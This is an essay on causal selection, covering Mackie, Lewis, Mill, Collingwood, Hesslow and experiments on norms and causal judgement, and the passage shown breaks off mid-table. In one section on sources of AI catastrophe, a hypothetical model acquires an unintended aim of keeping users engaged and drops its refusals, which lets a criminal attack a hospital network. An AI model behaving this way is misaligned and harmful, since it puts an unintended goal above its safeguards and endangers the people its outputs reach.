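# Causal selection: how one condition comes to be called the cause of an AI catastrophe

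## Why one condition among many gets called the cause

Causal selection means singling out one or a few of the many conditions an event depended on as "the cause". Accident investigators do it as part of their job, courts do it when they decide who has to pay for an injury, and people who worry about artificial intelligence do it when they argue over where an AI disaster would come from. Philosophers have written about it since at least the 1840s, and psychologists have more recently begun to study it experimentally.

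The stock example is a house fire. Suppose that the wiring behind a socket short-circuits and ignites a stack of newspapers that somebody had left against the socket, and the house catches fire. The fire needed the short circuit, the newspapers and oxygen, but investigators will name the short circuit as the cause and would not blame the oxygen.

All three factors were causally relevant to the fire, meaning that each made a difference to whether it happened. A causally relevant factor that people do not single out is a background condition. Lawyers and philosophers commonly check for causal relevance with the but-for test. They imagine the situation without the factor, changing as little else as possible, and ask whether the event would still have happened. In *Causation*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1973) built a theory on this idea. If two events both happened, and the second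 would not have happened without the first, then the second depends causally on the first, and the first is one of its causes. To judge what would have happened, Lewis looks to the possible situations that most resemble the actual one overall. To test whether the newspapers were relevant, we therefore imagine the same house on the same night with a bare floor by the socket.

An event depends on many factors. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, give the example of sending an email, which depends on the sender pressing "send" but also on the electricity supply, the oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion.

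### Mackie's analysis of the fire

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) considered a fire much like this one and asked what investigators mean when they say that a short circuit caused it. He answered that the short circuit was an indispensable member of a group of conditions that together were enough to start the fire. The short circuit would not have started a fire with nothing flammable nearby, or with a good sprinkler in the right place. The investigators also know that an overturned oil stove could have set the house alight, so they don't mean that the fire required a short circuit.

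Letters make the idea easier to check. Let A be the short circuit, B the newspapers beside it, and C the lack of a sprinkler over that spot. Suppose, to keep things small, that the house could have caught fire in only one other way, by a lit oil stove tipping over (D) onto a rug (E). Then the house catches fire if, and only if, this holds:

(A and B and C) or (D and E)

Each bracket is a set of conditions sufficient for the fire, with nothing in it to spare. Oxygen would belong in both brackets, and the formula leaves it out for the moment. Mackie's name for a factor in the position of A is an INUS condition. The initials stand for an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the event. The short circuit meets all four clauses:

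- Insufficient: a short circuit alone starts no fire. Over a bare floor it would have scorched the socket and no more.
- Necessary part: newspapers under a ceiling with no sprinkler do not light themselves, so B and C without A are not enough. Mackie means only that A is not redundant within its bracket. Something else, such as a dropped match, might have done the same job.
- Unnecessary: the house did not need the first bracket in order to burn, because the stove and the rug would have done.
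- Sufficient: given A, B and C together, the house catches fire.

The newspapers are also an INUS condition of the fire. A stack of newspapers can't start a fire alone, so it is insufficient. It is not redundant, because a short circuit with no sprinkler above it starts no fire if there is nothing to ignite. The full set of conditions is the same as before, and it is still unnecessary but sufficient for the fire. The missing sprinkler is an INUS condition too, although it is only an absence.

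Under Mackie's formal definition, A is an INUS condition of an event P when, for some X and some Y, "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X is "B and C" for the short circuit and "A and C" for the newspapers. The order of the letters inside the bracket doesn't matter, so any factor in it can come first, and the newspapers qualify just as the short circuit does.

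The investigators make a substantial claim when they say that the short circuit caused the fire. On Mackie's account, they are claiming that it was at least an INUS condition, that it occurred, that the rest of its bracket was in place, and that no rival bracket was complete. The last of these rules out the stove, and anyone who found the stove on its side could challenge it. But a person who said that the newspapers caused the fire would be making claims of the same form, and all of them would be true. The analysis therefore separates the fire's causes from everything else without giving a reason to name the short circuit in the report and leave out the newspapers.

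Philosophers have since moved from regularity theories like Mackie's towards theories like Lewis's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021). Which kind is right makes no difference for the fire. If the stove stayed upright, removing any one of A, B and C leaves no bracket complete and no fire, so every factor that Mackie counts also passes the but-for test.

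The but-for test and the analysis can give different answers when something else was ready to bring about the same result. Mackie discusses a barn full of straw that lightning strikes at the very moment a tramp throws a burning cigarette end into it. Either one would have burned the barn without the other, so neither passes the but-for test. Mackie thought that ordinary speakers also hesitate to call either one the cause, and that the ordinary concept of a cause does not settle the matter. In another of his cases, Smith and Jones commit a crime, but their chief would have sent other members of the gang if they had not. They also fail the but-for test, yet nobody hesitates to say they caused the crime, because only they actually carried it out. A condition can therefore fail the but-for test and still be a cause, and the test is most reliable when nothing else was ready to produce the same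 result.

### The causal field

Mackie offered an explanation of why oxygen isn't called the cause of a house fire. On his view, a causal question is incomplete until we know the range of cases within which the questioner wants to find a difference, which he called the causal field. The fire investigators want to know why this house burned on this night and not on any other night of its history, so the history of the house is their field. Oxygen was present on all the other nights too, so it can't distinguish the night of the fire from the rest, but the short circuit can.

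Some experimental evidence supports this. James Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* cites 1991 work in which the psychologists Cheng and Novick found that people do not judge a factor to be a cause at all when it is always present, as oxygen nearly always is on Earth. Woodward therefore prefers dry leaves to oxygen as an example of a background condition. People will agree that the leaves mattered to a fire but still name the match as the cause.

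Which condition gets called the cause depends on the field. Mackie borrowed the example of a man with skin cancer. If someone asks why he developed it now and not earlier in his life, a correct answer may be that he was exposed to radiation. If someone asks why he developed it when other men with the same exposure did not, the answer must be something else, perhaps his constitution, because every man in that field was exposed. The same is true of the fire. If a power surge short-circuited the same socket in every house on a street of identically built houses, and only one burned, the newspapers would explain why that one did.

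Even oxygen can be called the cause of a fire. Bebb and Beebee retell a thought experiment in which scientists from Venus and forest rangers both study a forest fire that lightning started. On this imaginary Venus, lightning is common and oxygen is rare, and philosophers generally suppose that the Venusians would call oxygen the cause. This is a guess, but it fits what Cheng and Novick found in people.

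The causal field does not always single out one cause, however. Mackie conceded that people can generally choose arbitrarily whether to treat a feature as part of the field or as a condition within it, provided they don't do both at once. If the owner of the house had kept newspapers by that socket for twenty years, an investigator could reasonably count them as part of the house and exclude them, like the oxygen, from the candidate causes. If the newspapers arrived that afternoon, they distinguish the night of the fire from earlier nights as well as the short circuit does, so the field leaves two candidates. By the time of his 1974 book, *The Cement of the Universe*, Mackie was relying on a further explanation. According to the lecture notes *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, he held that some of the remaining "conditions" really are causes, and that speakers leave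 them out because of what they are trying to explain.

Which condition gets called the cause therefore depends on both interests and facts. The person asking chooses the field, and people with different jobs to do will choose different fields for the same event. Once the field is fixed, what differed within it is a matter of fact.

### Near causes, far causes and legal causes

Some people would trace the fire further back than the short circuit, perhaps to an electrician who fitted a cable too thin for the load. The cable ran hot for years, its insulation cracked, the bare wires touched and short-circuited, the newspapers caught, and the house burned. Causes near the end of the chain are called proximate, and causes further back are called distal. The terms are relative, so the short circuit is proximate compared with the electrician's mistake but distal compared with the burning newspapers.

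Neither Mackie nor Lewis gives special status to the events closest to the effect. Lewis defines a causal chain as a series of events in which each depends on the one before, and he counts the first event as a cause of the last even if the last would have happened some other way without it. By that definition, the electrician's mistake is a cause of the fire, however many years passed between them.

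People do tend to pick a condition close to the effect, and John Stuart Mill (1843) offered a reason in *Of The Law Of Universal Causation*, a chapter of *A System of Logic*. A man eats a certain dish and dies of it. His death also required a particular bodily constitution and perhaps a particular state of health that day, but everyone says the dish killed him. Mill's explanation is that the other conditions were states that could have lasted indefinitely without harm, whereas eating the dish was an event that completed the set of conditions, and the effect began at once. The event therefore seems more closely connected to the death than the other conditions do. Mill thought this was an illusion, because the man would have lived if any one of the conditions had been missing.

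He also noticed that people do not keep to the habit. They say that the enemy surprised an army because the sentinel was off his post, which is an absence rather than an event.

In law, a "proximate cause" is one close enough to the injury to carry liability, which is a judgement about responsibility. It need not be the last cause before the injury. In *CSX v. McBride*, a case about an injured railroad worker, the U.S. Supreme Court (2011) treated the term as shorthand for the idea that injuries have countless causes and not all of them should make somebody liable.

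In the same decision, the U.S. Supreme Court revisited an older case, *Rogers*, that shows the gap between the two senses. A railroad employee was burning vegetation along the track when a passing train fanned the flames. The fire spread to the top of the culvert where he stood, and he slipped on sloping gravel while trying to get away and was badly hurt. In the everyday sense, the slip is the proximate cause and the train is a distal one. But the worker was suing his employer, and the federal statute that covers railroad employees makes a railroad liable if its negligence played any part in the injury. Ordinary injury law sets a stricter standard, so the same facts could make the railroad liable under the statute but not outside it.

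### Whether the choice follows rules

"The real Cause, is the whole of these antecedents," Mill concluded, and strictly speaking nobody has the right to call one of them alone the cause. His example was a stone that sinks in water. People may say that it sinks because of the earth, because it lies within range of the earth's attraction, or because it is denser than water. Each answer is acceptable in conversation, but none is the whole cause. Mill thought the "capricious manner" in which people distinguish causes from conditions was the best evidence that the distinction has no scientific basis.

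Another of Mill's examples fits the word "capricious" less well. When a chairman's casting vote decides a measure, people sometimes say that this one person caused everything that followed. Mill observes that the chairman's vote contributed no more than any other vote in favour, and that people single it out to stress the chairman's individual responsibility. A listener who knew of that purpose in advance could have predicted whom the speaker would name.

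Lewis was interested in what makes something one of an event's causes at all, and he set aside how people choose among them. He remarked that people may pick out the abnormal causes, or those under human control, or those they think good or bad, or just those they want to talk about, and added, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." Bebb and Beebee call this conception of causation egalitarian because it gives equal status to every factor that an event depended on. This conception also has a practical justification. A court may need to establish what harm a defendant's carelessness led to before it considers whether the defendant is culpable, and it cannot do so if the word "caused" already implies culpability.

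The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré took the opposite view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003), they argued that lawyers, historians and ordinary people nearly all refuse to call oxygen the cause of a fire, and nearly all accept a short circuit or a dropped cigarette. People choosing at random would not agree so well. Hart and Honoré also held that causal words distinguish causes from mere conditions as part of their meaning. If they are right about that, people's intuitions may not be able to inform Lewis's neutral notion.

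Woodward's reply to that last point seems a good one. People could not select between the leaves and the lightning unless they already recognised that both mattered to the fire. He adds a case in which selection plays no part. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Everybody says that Suzy's rock broke the bottle, and it seems to make no difference which child throws rocks more often. In experiments with simulated collisions, people likewise gave the cause that got there first the highest possible rating and the one that came too late a rating of zero, however common either was. When an event needs both factors, by contrast, people typically rate one above the other, and neither rating reaches the top or bottom of the scale.

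This supports one part of Lewis's view, that people can judge what made a difference without singling out one condition as the cause. Woodward rejects the other part, that selection is too unsystematic to be worth studying, because experiments keep finding patterns in it. For example, when an event needed several factors at once, people tend to pick the abnormal one.

Mill's claim that people choose "the cause" capriciously may also be compatible with Hart and Honoré's claim that the choice follows regular principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes one way to reconcile them, in which speakers disagree about "the cause" because they are pursuing different inquiries, and agree once the inquiry is settled. On this view, rules determine which condition people select within an inquiry, but not which inquiry they pursue. Someone who knows that investigators are comparing one night with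 other nights can predict that they will say "the short circuit". This leaves open whether some questions are better than others, or whether people simply ask what suits them.

### Names for the source of an AI catastrophe

That open point matters most when the event to be explained is large and nobody has agreed on the question. People who write about AI catastrophes commonly sort them by source into misalignment, misuse and structural risk. In misalignment, an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Structural risk comes from the incentives and circumstances in which people build and use AI, rather than from any one system or person.

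Each of these is a candidate for "the source" of a catastrophe, and a single catastrophe can involve several of them, though the headings can give the impression that it belongs under only one. Suppose several companies are racing each other, and one of them releases a model before it has finished testing. The model has picked up an unintended aim of keeping users engaged at any cost, and it will drop its refusals to do so. A criminal discovers this and uses the model to shut down a hospital network. Without the race, the company would have finished its tests, without the unintended aim, the model would have refused, and without the criminal, there would have been no attack. Structural risk, misalignment and misuse are all in one bracket, like A, B and C in the fire, and a person who files the disaster under misuse has chosen one of them much as the investigators chose the short circuit.

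## A car skids and three people name three causes

In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood described a car that skids on a corner, overturns and bursts into flames. The driver thinks he took the corner too fast and resolves to drive more carefully. The county surveyor, who looks after the roads, thinks the surface was defective and that the county needs skid-proof roads. The manufacturer thinks the design was defective and that the car needs a lower centre of gravity.

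Suppose the car would have stayed upright at a lower speed, on a better surface, or with a lower centre of gravity. All three factors then pass the but-for test. The three people could agree on how the accident happened, and each would still name a different factor as the cause.

### Collingwood's control principle

According to Collingwood, each person names the condition he can do something about. *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* (Popa, 2016) sets out the three senses of "cause" that he distinguished. In the first, causing people to act means giving them a motive, as when news of a coming snowstorm causes a traveller to cancel a trip. In the second, the cause of a natural event is something we can produce or prevent in order to produce or prevent the event. In the third, one event in nature brings about another, whether or not anybody can control either. The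 three people at the corner are using the second sense. Collingwood had already suggested in a 1938 paper, *On the So-Called Idea of Causation*, that people who use "cause" this way would do better to talk about means and ends.

If a cause is a means, then what counts as the cause varies from person to person, because people can control different things. Collingwood called this the relativity of causes. Kronfeldner (2014), in *How norms make causes*, retells another of his examples, in which a car stops while climbing a hill. The hill is causally relevant, because climbing takes more power than driving on level ground, and so is a loose high-tension cable in the engine. The driver can reattach the cable but can't flatten the hill, so Collingwood thought it right to call the cable the cause and pointless to mention the hill. He also accepted the odd consequence that a person who can do nothing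 about an event has no cause to name, writing that "for a mere spectator there are no causes."

Ordinary speech doesn't fit this view very well. People name lightning as the cause of a forest fire, although nobody can do much about lightning. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the legal philosophers who argued that causal selection follows principles, described a peasant who blames a famine on drought, which no peasant can prevent. People also name causes that only somebody else can control. Collingwood's three characters are unusually ready to look at their own part in the accident. In court, we would expect the driver to talk about the road and the manufacturer to talk about the driver's speed.

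People also leave out things they do control. The driver could have avoided the accident by staying at home, but he is unlikely to call going out the cause.

Kronfeldner's revision accounts for some of these cases. On this view, people single out the factors they are willing to change, or would like someone else to change, and treat whatever they want to keep as background. When children playing with matches burn down a barn, the neighbours name the game as the cause because they want it to stop. They don't mention the oxygen, which they want to keep. The driver leaves out the trip because he intends to go on driving. The revision also explains why people name causes they can't change themselves, since a pedestrian can want the county to mend the road.

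Willingness to control explains the drought case less well. Kronfeldner allows that people may name a cause nobody can control yet, if they hope somebody will one day. But a peasant without that hope can still say that the drought caused the famine, and everyone will understand him. Kronfeldner claims only that willingness to control is one principle among several, which seems about right.

### Four explanations of one death

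The philosopher of science N. R. Hanson gave a similar example in 1958, in which somebody dies in a road accident. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brake blocks, and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. Bas van Fraassen made the example well known among philosophers in 1980, and *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) quotes it.

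All four experts could sign a statement that the shrubbery hid the turning, the negligent driver saw the danger too late, the faulty brakes then failed to stop the carriage, and the victim bled to death after the collision, since it contradicts none of their answers. They would disagree if the barrister added that the brakes were sound, or that the driver's negligence meant the carriage-builder owed the family nothing. The first dispute would be about the facts and the second about liability, and neither follows from their having named different causes.

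They seem to be answering different questions, but there are two views of how different the questions are. Van Fraassen concluded that no single relation connects explanations with what they explain, and that each context supplies its own standard of relevance. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that this places no limits on explanation, since anything could explain anything under a suitably chosen standard. Harding and colleagues offer a simpler account, in which all four experts describe parts of the same causal network. On their account, the victim's death depended on each factor in the same sense, and context affects only which part is worth mentioning.

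The simpler diagnosis is better because it explains how an expert could be wrong. If the shrubbery had been too short to hide anything, the planner's answer would be false, no matter how much planners care about shrubs.

Harding and colleagues also argue that the experts' jobs matter mainly as clues to their audiences. Readers imagine the physician writing an autopsy report for the police, the barrister addressing a jury, and the carriage-builder talking to engineers who will design the next model. If the physician had instead seen the crash and had to testify about whether the driver was distracted, describing internal injuries would not help the court. This is a problem for Collingwood's principle, which is based on what the speaker can control. The barrister can't do anything about the driver's negligence, but the jury can convict the driver.

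### Hesslow's contrasts

People asking "why?" often leave part of the question unsaid. Harding and colleagues use the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Depending on whether the stress falls on "Adam" or "apple", the question is why Adam rather than somebody else ate it, or why he ate the apple rather than something else. In both cases the answer has to explain a contrast between what happened and a particular alternative.

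Germund Hesslow, a Swedish neuroscientist and philosopher, built an account of causal selection on this idea in a 1988 essay, *The Problem of Causal Selection*. On his account, we never explain simply that a car overturned. We explain why this car overturned when some other car, or the same car on some other occasion, did not. A condition answers the question if it meets two requirements:

- The outcome depended on it.
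- It was present in the case we are explaining and absent from the case we are comparing it with.

Collingwood's accident shows how this works. Suppose that the car took the corner at 60 miles per hour, that the surface was worn, and that the car had a high centre of gravity. Suppose also that we know of three occasions on which a car stayed upright:

| Case | Speed | Surface | Centre of gravity | Outcome |
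|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accident | 60 mph | worn | high | overturned |
| Same car, same corner, the day before | 40 mph | worn | high | stayed upright |
| Same car, an equally sharp corner a minute earlier | 60 mph | good | high | stayed upright |
| Another make of car, same corner, a minute later | 60 mph | worn | low | stayed upright |

If we ask why the car overturned today and not yesterday, the answer is its speed, because the surface and the design were the same on both days. If we ask why it overturned at this corner and not at the one before, the answer is the surface rather than its speed, because the car took both corners at 60. If we ask why it overturned when the next car did not, the answer is the design. All three questions are about the same accident, shown in the first row of the table, but each compares it with a different case.

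Hesslow concluded that when people select a cause, they are selecting what to explain. This makes Mackie's causal field more exact by specifying which cases within the field we compare. It also covers several other principles philosophers had proposed. For example, people tend to name abnormal conditions, and an abnormal condition is one missing from the ordinary cases they compare the event with.

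The comparison need not be with an ordinary case, however. Hart and Honoré described a man with an ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. Hart and Honoré thought each named what was abnormal from their own point of view, since the wife is used to the ulcer and the doctor knows that most people can eat parsnips. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, objected that the parsnips would still explain the indigestion if the man ate them at every meal, and so would the ulcer if most people had one. Contrasts can account for this, because the wife could be comparing the meal with one without parsnips, even if he has never had such a meal, and the doctor could be comparing the man with a healthy man, even if healthy men are rare.

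Like Mackie's causal field, a contrast can leave more than one candidate cause. If it rained on the day of the accident but not the day before, the two days differ in weather as well as speed. Comparing the accident with another wet day, when the driver took the corner at 40, might separate the rain from the speed.

A closer comparison doesn't help when the candidates are links in the same chain. Suppose the driver's alarm clock failed, so he was late, so he drove too fast, so the car overturned. The day before, the alarm rang and he drove slowly. The failed alarm, the lateness and the speed were all absent that day, and the overturning depended on all three. Comparing the two days rules out the road surface and the design as the cause, but it doesn't settle which link to name. The same problem arises with the physician and the barrister in Hanson's example, because an uneventful journey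 involves neither the haemorrhage nor the negligence.

### What the listener can do and what the listener knows

Whether to name the alarm or the speed as the cause depends on who is listening. A traffic officer can enforce a speed limit but has no power over alarm clocks, so it is more useful to tell the officer about the speed. The driver's wife may already know that he speeds whenever he is late, so she would learn more from hearing that his alarm didn't go off.

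Interests can therefore affect the choice of cause in three separate ways. They determine which contrast people want explained, which factors someone can change, and which facts the listener doesn't already know. Collingwood focused on control and Hesslow on the contrast. Harding and colleagues model the listener's part mathematically, treating an explanation as good to the extent that it helps the listener achieve his goals.

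The model has three steps. First, the listener considers several possibilities for what depends on what. When he hears "it happened because of X", he discards every possibility in which X was not a cause. Second, the speaker works out how he would react to each answer she could give and chooses the one that will lead him to the best decision, allowing for the effort of saying it. Third, the listener, knowing how she chooses, draws further conclusions from what she left out. The explanation's value is how much better he can expect to do after hearing it than he would have done without it.

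One of their examples is about a thatched house that burns down during a drought. Bob lives nearby and is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof. He knows about the thatch and the drought, but not how they contribute to fires. He thinks four possibilities are equally likely: only thatch matters, only drought matters, a fire needs both, or either is enough. Alice knows that the fire needed both, and she can give one short answer.

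If Alice says "because the roof was thatched", Bob can rule out that only drought matters, and if she says "because of the drought", he can rule out that only thatch matters. Each answer removes one of four possibilities, so the two are equally informative, but they are not equally useful. Replacing the roof is worth 0 to Bob in every case, and keeping it is worth −1 if thatch contributes to fires and +1 if it does not. After the first answer, thatch contributes in all three remaining possibilities, so keeping the roof is worth −1. After the second, thatch contributes in two of the three, so keeping the roof is worth −1/3 on average.

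The model assumes that people choose the better option more reliably when its advantage is larger. If we set the reliability parameter to 1, Bob replaces his roof about 73% of the time after hearing about the thatch and about 58% of the time after hearing about the drought. Alice should therefore name the thatch. This effect depends on Bob being fallible, because if he always chose the better option, he would replace the roof after either answer, since keeping it has a negative expected value in both cases.

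In the next version of the example, Bob may instead be wondering whether to move somewhere without droughts, and Alice thinks the two decisions equally likely, so neither answer is more useful than the other. But if Bob already knows that drought contributed to the fire, hearing it again won't help him with either decision, and the thatch becomes the better thing to name. Earlier theories made it a rule that an explanation must contain something new to the listener. In this model, the preference for new information follows from the speaker's wish to be useful.

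An explanation usually names a cause the listener doesn't already know, but there are exceptions. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob knows that his lateness is part of the reason but wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. When Alice says "because you were late", she names a cause Bob already knew about. He still learns that the birthday didn't matter, because she would have mentioned it if it had, so he knows not to apologise for it.

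In all of these examples the speaker knows the facts and wants only to help. Harding and colleagues say that future work could drop both assumptions. A manufacturer defending a lawsuit is not trying to help the listener decide well, so the model doesn't yet cover many arguments over the cause of a disaster. It describes a good answer, which we can use as a standard for judging answers from people who have something to lose.

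### Whether the choice is subjective

If the cause depends on who is asking, who is listening and what they want, causal selection may seem subjective. A speaker who says "the cause was the road" would be telling us about his own concerns, and nobody could correct him. The philosophers Bebb and Beebee raise a related worry, which Woodward discusses. Some plants die because nobody waters them. People say that the gardener's failure to water them was a cause of their death and that the Queen's was not, although the plants would have lived if either had watered them. If both judgements are true, the difference seems to come from our expectation that gardeners water plants. In that case, whether something is a cause would depend partly on our expectations.

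Woodward replies that people can ask many different causal questions about the same situation, and that their interests determine which one they ask. Once they have chosen a question, whether an answer is correct is often an objective matter. Someone who asks about a drug's effect by one particular route through the body wants different information from someone who asks about its total effect, but their interests don't determine either answer.

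The table of cornering cars supports this. Suppose a customer asks the manufacturer why its car overturned at a corner where another make stayed upright at the same speed. The manufacturer would like to say that the driver was going too fast, but that is a wrong answer to this question, whatever the manufacturer prefers. The manufacturer can change the subject to what the driver did the day before, but the customer can point out that this is a different question. Woodward's "often" is a sensible qualification, because a question can be too loose to have a single answer, as with the alarm clock and the speed.

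Woodward adds that people can select the wrong cause given their own goals. Suppose that malnutrition doesn't kill by itself but does kill in combination with any one of many infections, and a malnourished patient catches one of them and dies. Woodward expects that a coroner would very likely name the infection as the cause, and that some public health researchers would name the malnutrition. Without this infection, the patient might well have caught another and died, but with better nutrition she would have survived any of them. Someone who wants to prevent such deaths would therefore do better to improve nutrition than to tackle the infections one by one, and Woodward thinks there is much to be said for naming the malnutrition. He knows of no experiments on what people choose in cases like this.

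That argument works because it assumes the aim is to prevent such deaths. A doctor treating the patient that evening, with an antibiotic available, needs somebody to name the infection. Neither the doctor nor the public health researcher is mistaken about the facts, and Woodward's reply doesn't settle whose question an inquiry should ask when it has time or money for only one.

The philosopher W. H. Dray thought that choosing between such questions often requires a value judgement. In *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* (1986), he returns to Hart and Honoré's famine, which the peasant blames on the drought and the World Food Authority blames on the government's failure to store grain. The peasant compares this year with years of normal rain, and expects little of his government. The Authority compares what this government did with what other governments do, or ought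 to do, where drought is common. Dray points out that the Authority's standard is morally more demanding, since it refuses to treat the government's past neglect as normal just because it is usual.

Dray found the same thing in a dispute between historians over the origins of the Second World War. A. J. P. Taylor argued that Hitler's foreign policy was normal for a country as powerful as Germany, and that the real cause was the failure of the other powers either to keep Germany weak or to let it regain its natural weight. Hugh Trevor-Roper disagreed partly about the facts, since he held that Hitler was far more aggressive than earlier German leaders. But Taylor also judged Hitler against several centuries of great-power politics, while Trevor-Roper judged him against a shorter and more recent period in which he thought states had begun to hold themselves to higher standards. Better archives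 could settle how aggressive Hitler was compared with earlier leaders, but not which period to judge him against.

The choice of question can also determine who has to act. Drawing on work by two historians, Kronfeldner describes how public explanations of cancer slowly changed during the 1980s. Until then, governments mostly set limits on radiation and chemical emissions, and the usual answer to what caused cancer was "industry". Then scientists found that people differ in how well their cells repair damage, and officials found that many of the hazards were too closely tied to modern life to remove. Health advice increasingly told people to strengthen their own defences, for example by eating fresh vegetables, and the blame shifted towards those who had not. Exposure explains why exposed people get cancer more often than unexposed people, while cell repair may explain why one exposed person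 gets cancer and another does not. Research can answer both questions, but it can't settle whether a government should give priority to reducing emissions or changing diets.

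## A shortage of pens and the effect of norms on causal verdicts

In everyday life people seldom argue about which contrast to explain, because they usually compare what happened with what normally happens. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré made this idea central to *Causation in the Law* (1959). According to *Commonsense causation in the law* (Summers, 2018), they described a cause as "essentially something which interferes with or intervenes in the course of events" that would normally take place. On this principle oxygen isn't the cause of a house fire, but Hart and Honoré thought we might well call it the cause of a fire in a laboratory that took special precautions to keep oxygen out.

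They added that what is normal often depends on habit, custom or convention. This explains how an omission can be a cause. Driving in the dark without lights can cause an accident, because drivers normally switch them on. (A separate principle of theirs gives deliberate human acts a special status.)

British judges have often said that they choose the legal cause by common sense, as "the man in the street" would. The legal scholar Jane Stapleton calls such appeals "an empty slogan". Hart and Honoré suspected instead that judges were following unstated principles that other people follow too. Their evidence was their own sense of ordinary English, but experimenters can test claims about how ordinary people talk. Summers reviews the experiments and concludes that they bear out the abnormality principle.

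*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) distinguishes statistical norms, which concern what usually happens, from prescriptive norms, which concern what ought to happen. A sunny winter in Oregon departs from a statistical norm. Police officers who ignore a defendant's rights break a prescriptive norm, even where most officers do the same.

### The pen experiment

In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser tested whether breaking a prescriptive norm makes a person seem more of a cause. They gave 18 undergraduates a short story in which the receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but faculty members should buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, although the receptionist keeps emailing reminders of the rule. One Monday morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen.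 Later that day the receptionist needs to take an important message and has no pens left.

The students rated how far they agreed that Professor Smith caused the problem and that the assistant caused it. On average, they agreed that the professor caused it and disagreed that the assistant did.

We are meant to suppose that the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had left one on the desk, so both acts pass the but-for test. The professor's act was not unusual, since faculty members typically take pens. The only relevant difference is that it broke the rule. Bebb and Beebee point out that contrasts don't separate the two acts either, because the obvious alternative to each is not taking a pen. The professor's act would stand out if we compared that Monday with a day on which everyone obeyed the rule, but then we would be using the rule to choose the contrast.

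Eighteen students is a small sample, but other researchers have repeated the result many times. Bebb and Beebee list more than a dozen later studies and call the effect one of the most robust findings in experimental philosophy.

Some of these studies checked whether participants were responding to the rule. *Person as scientist, person as moralist* (Knobe, 2010) describes one by Roxborough and Cumby, who told participants that the assistants never took pens and the professors always did. The assistant's act was now the unusual one, but people still tended to name the professor as the cause. Phillips and colleagues instead changed the rule so that both groups could take pens, and participants were then significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In a third study, by Cushman and colleagues, participants' own moral views affected their answers. People who opposed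 abortion were more inclined than those who supported abortion rights to say that a woman's decision to seek one caused what happened afterwards.

### When both factors are needed and when either is enough

In the pen story, the receptionist's problem required both acts, so the structure is conjunctive. In a disjunctive structure, either factor alone would have been enough.

Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues compared the two structures in 2015 and found that one person's violation of a norm can affect how people judge someone else who followed the norms. In one story, Suzy and Billy enter a room at the same time and set off a motion detector that responds only when two people are present. Participants rated Suzy as less of a cause when Billy should not have been there than when he should have been, although Suzy did the same thing in both versions.

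The same thing happened with luck. Alex wins a game if a coin comes up heads and the total of two dice is high enough. The coin comes up heads and he rolls a 12. In one version he needs more than 2, which he is almost certain to get, and in the other he needs more than 11, which has a 1 in 36 chance. People were less inclined to say he won because of the coin when he needed the unlikely roll. Both effects disappeared when the experimenters changed the rules so that one person was enough to trigger the detector, or either the coin or the dice was enough to win.

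Icard and colleagues then predicted that when either of two factors is enough for the outcome, people would rate a factor as *less* of a cause if that factor itself was abnormal. In the stories for their first experiment, Billy either kept to a rule or broke it, while Suzy always behaved properly. The outcomes included a bridge collapse, the loss of computer data and the starting of a car. Each participant read one version of one story and rated their agreement with the statement that Billy caused the outcome, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The second experiment had the same design but used unlikely events instead of broken rules. Excluding people who failed questions about the story left 426 participants in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

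| Factor that people rated | Both factors needed | Either factor enough |
|---|---|---|
| Act that kept to the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Act that broke the rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Likely event | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Unlikely event | 5.58 | 3.89 |

When the outcome needed both factors, abnormality raised the rating, as in the pen story. Icard and colleagues call this abnormal inflation. When either factor was enough, abnormality lowered the rating, which they call abnormal deflation. The deflation effect was less than half the size of the inflation effect for broken rules, but it was statistically significant in both experiments and did not differ significantly in size between stories.

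Hart and Honoré's principle therefore holds only when the outcome needed both factors. In those cases, people tend to name as the cause whichever factor departed from the normal course of events.

### A formula for causal strength

Icard and colleagues had derived their prediction from a mathematical measure of causal strength. It starts from a picture of what people do when they judge a cause. Call the factor they are judging C and the other one A. Both occurred, and so did the effect. The process has three steps:

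1. The person imagines a situation in which C is either present or absent. The more normal C is, the more often she imagines it present.
2. If she has imagined C absent, she checks whether C was necessary. She keeps A as it actually was and asks whether the effect would have failed to happen.
3. If she has imagined C present, she checks whether C was sufficient. She lets A vary as it normally does and asks whether the effect would have happened.

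Each "yes" scores one point and each "no" scores nothing. Over many repetitions, the average score approaches this value:

strength of C = P(C absent) × necessity + P(C present) × sufficiency

When the effect requires both factors, C's necessity is 1, because the effect can't happen without C. Its sufficiency is P(A), the probability of A, because C brings about the effect only if A is there too. When either factor is enough, C's necessity is 0, because A would have produced the effect anyway, and its sufficiency is 1.

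Suppose lightning strikes a forest on one day in ten and the leaves are dry on nine days in ten. One day both happen and there is a fire. In the disjunctive case, we assume, unrealistically, that either condition can cause a fire without the other.

| | Lightning, P = 0.1 | Dry leaves, P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 |
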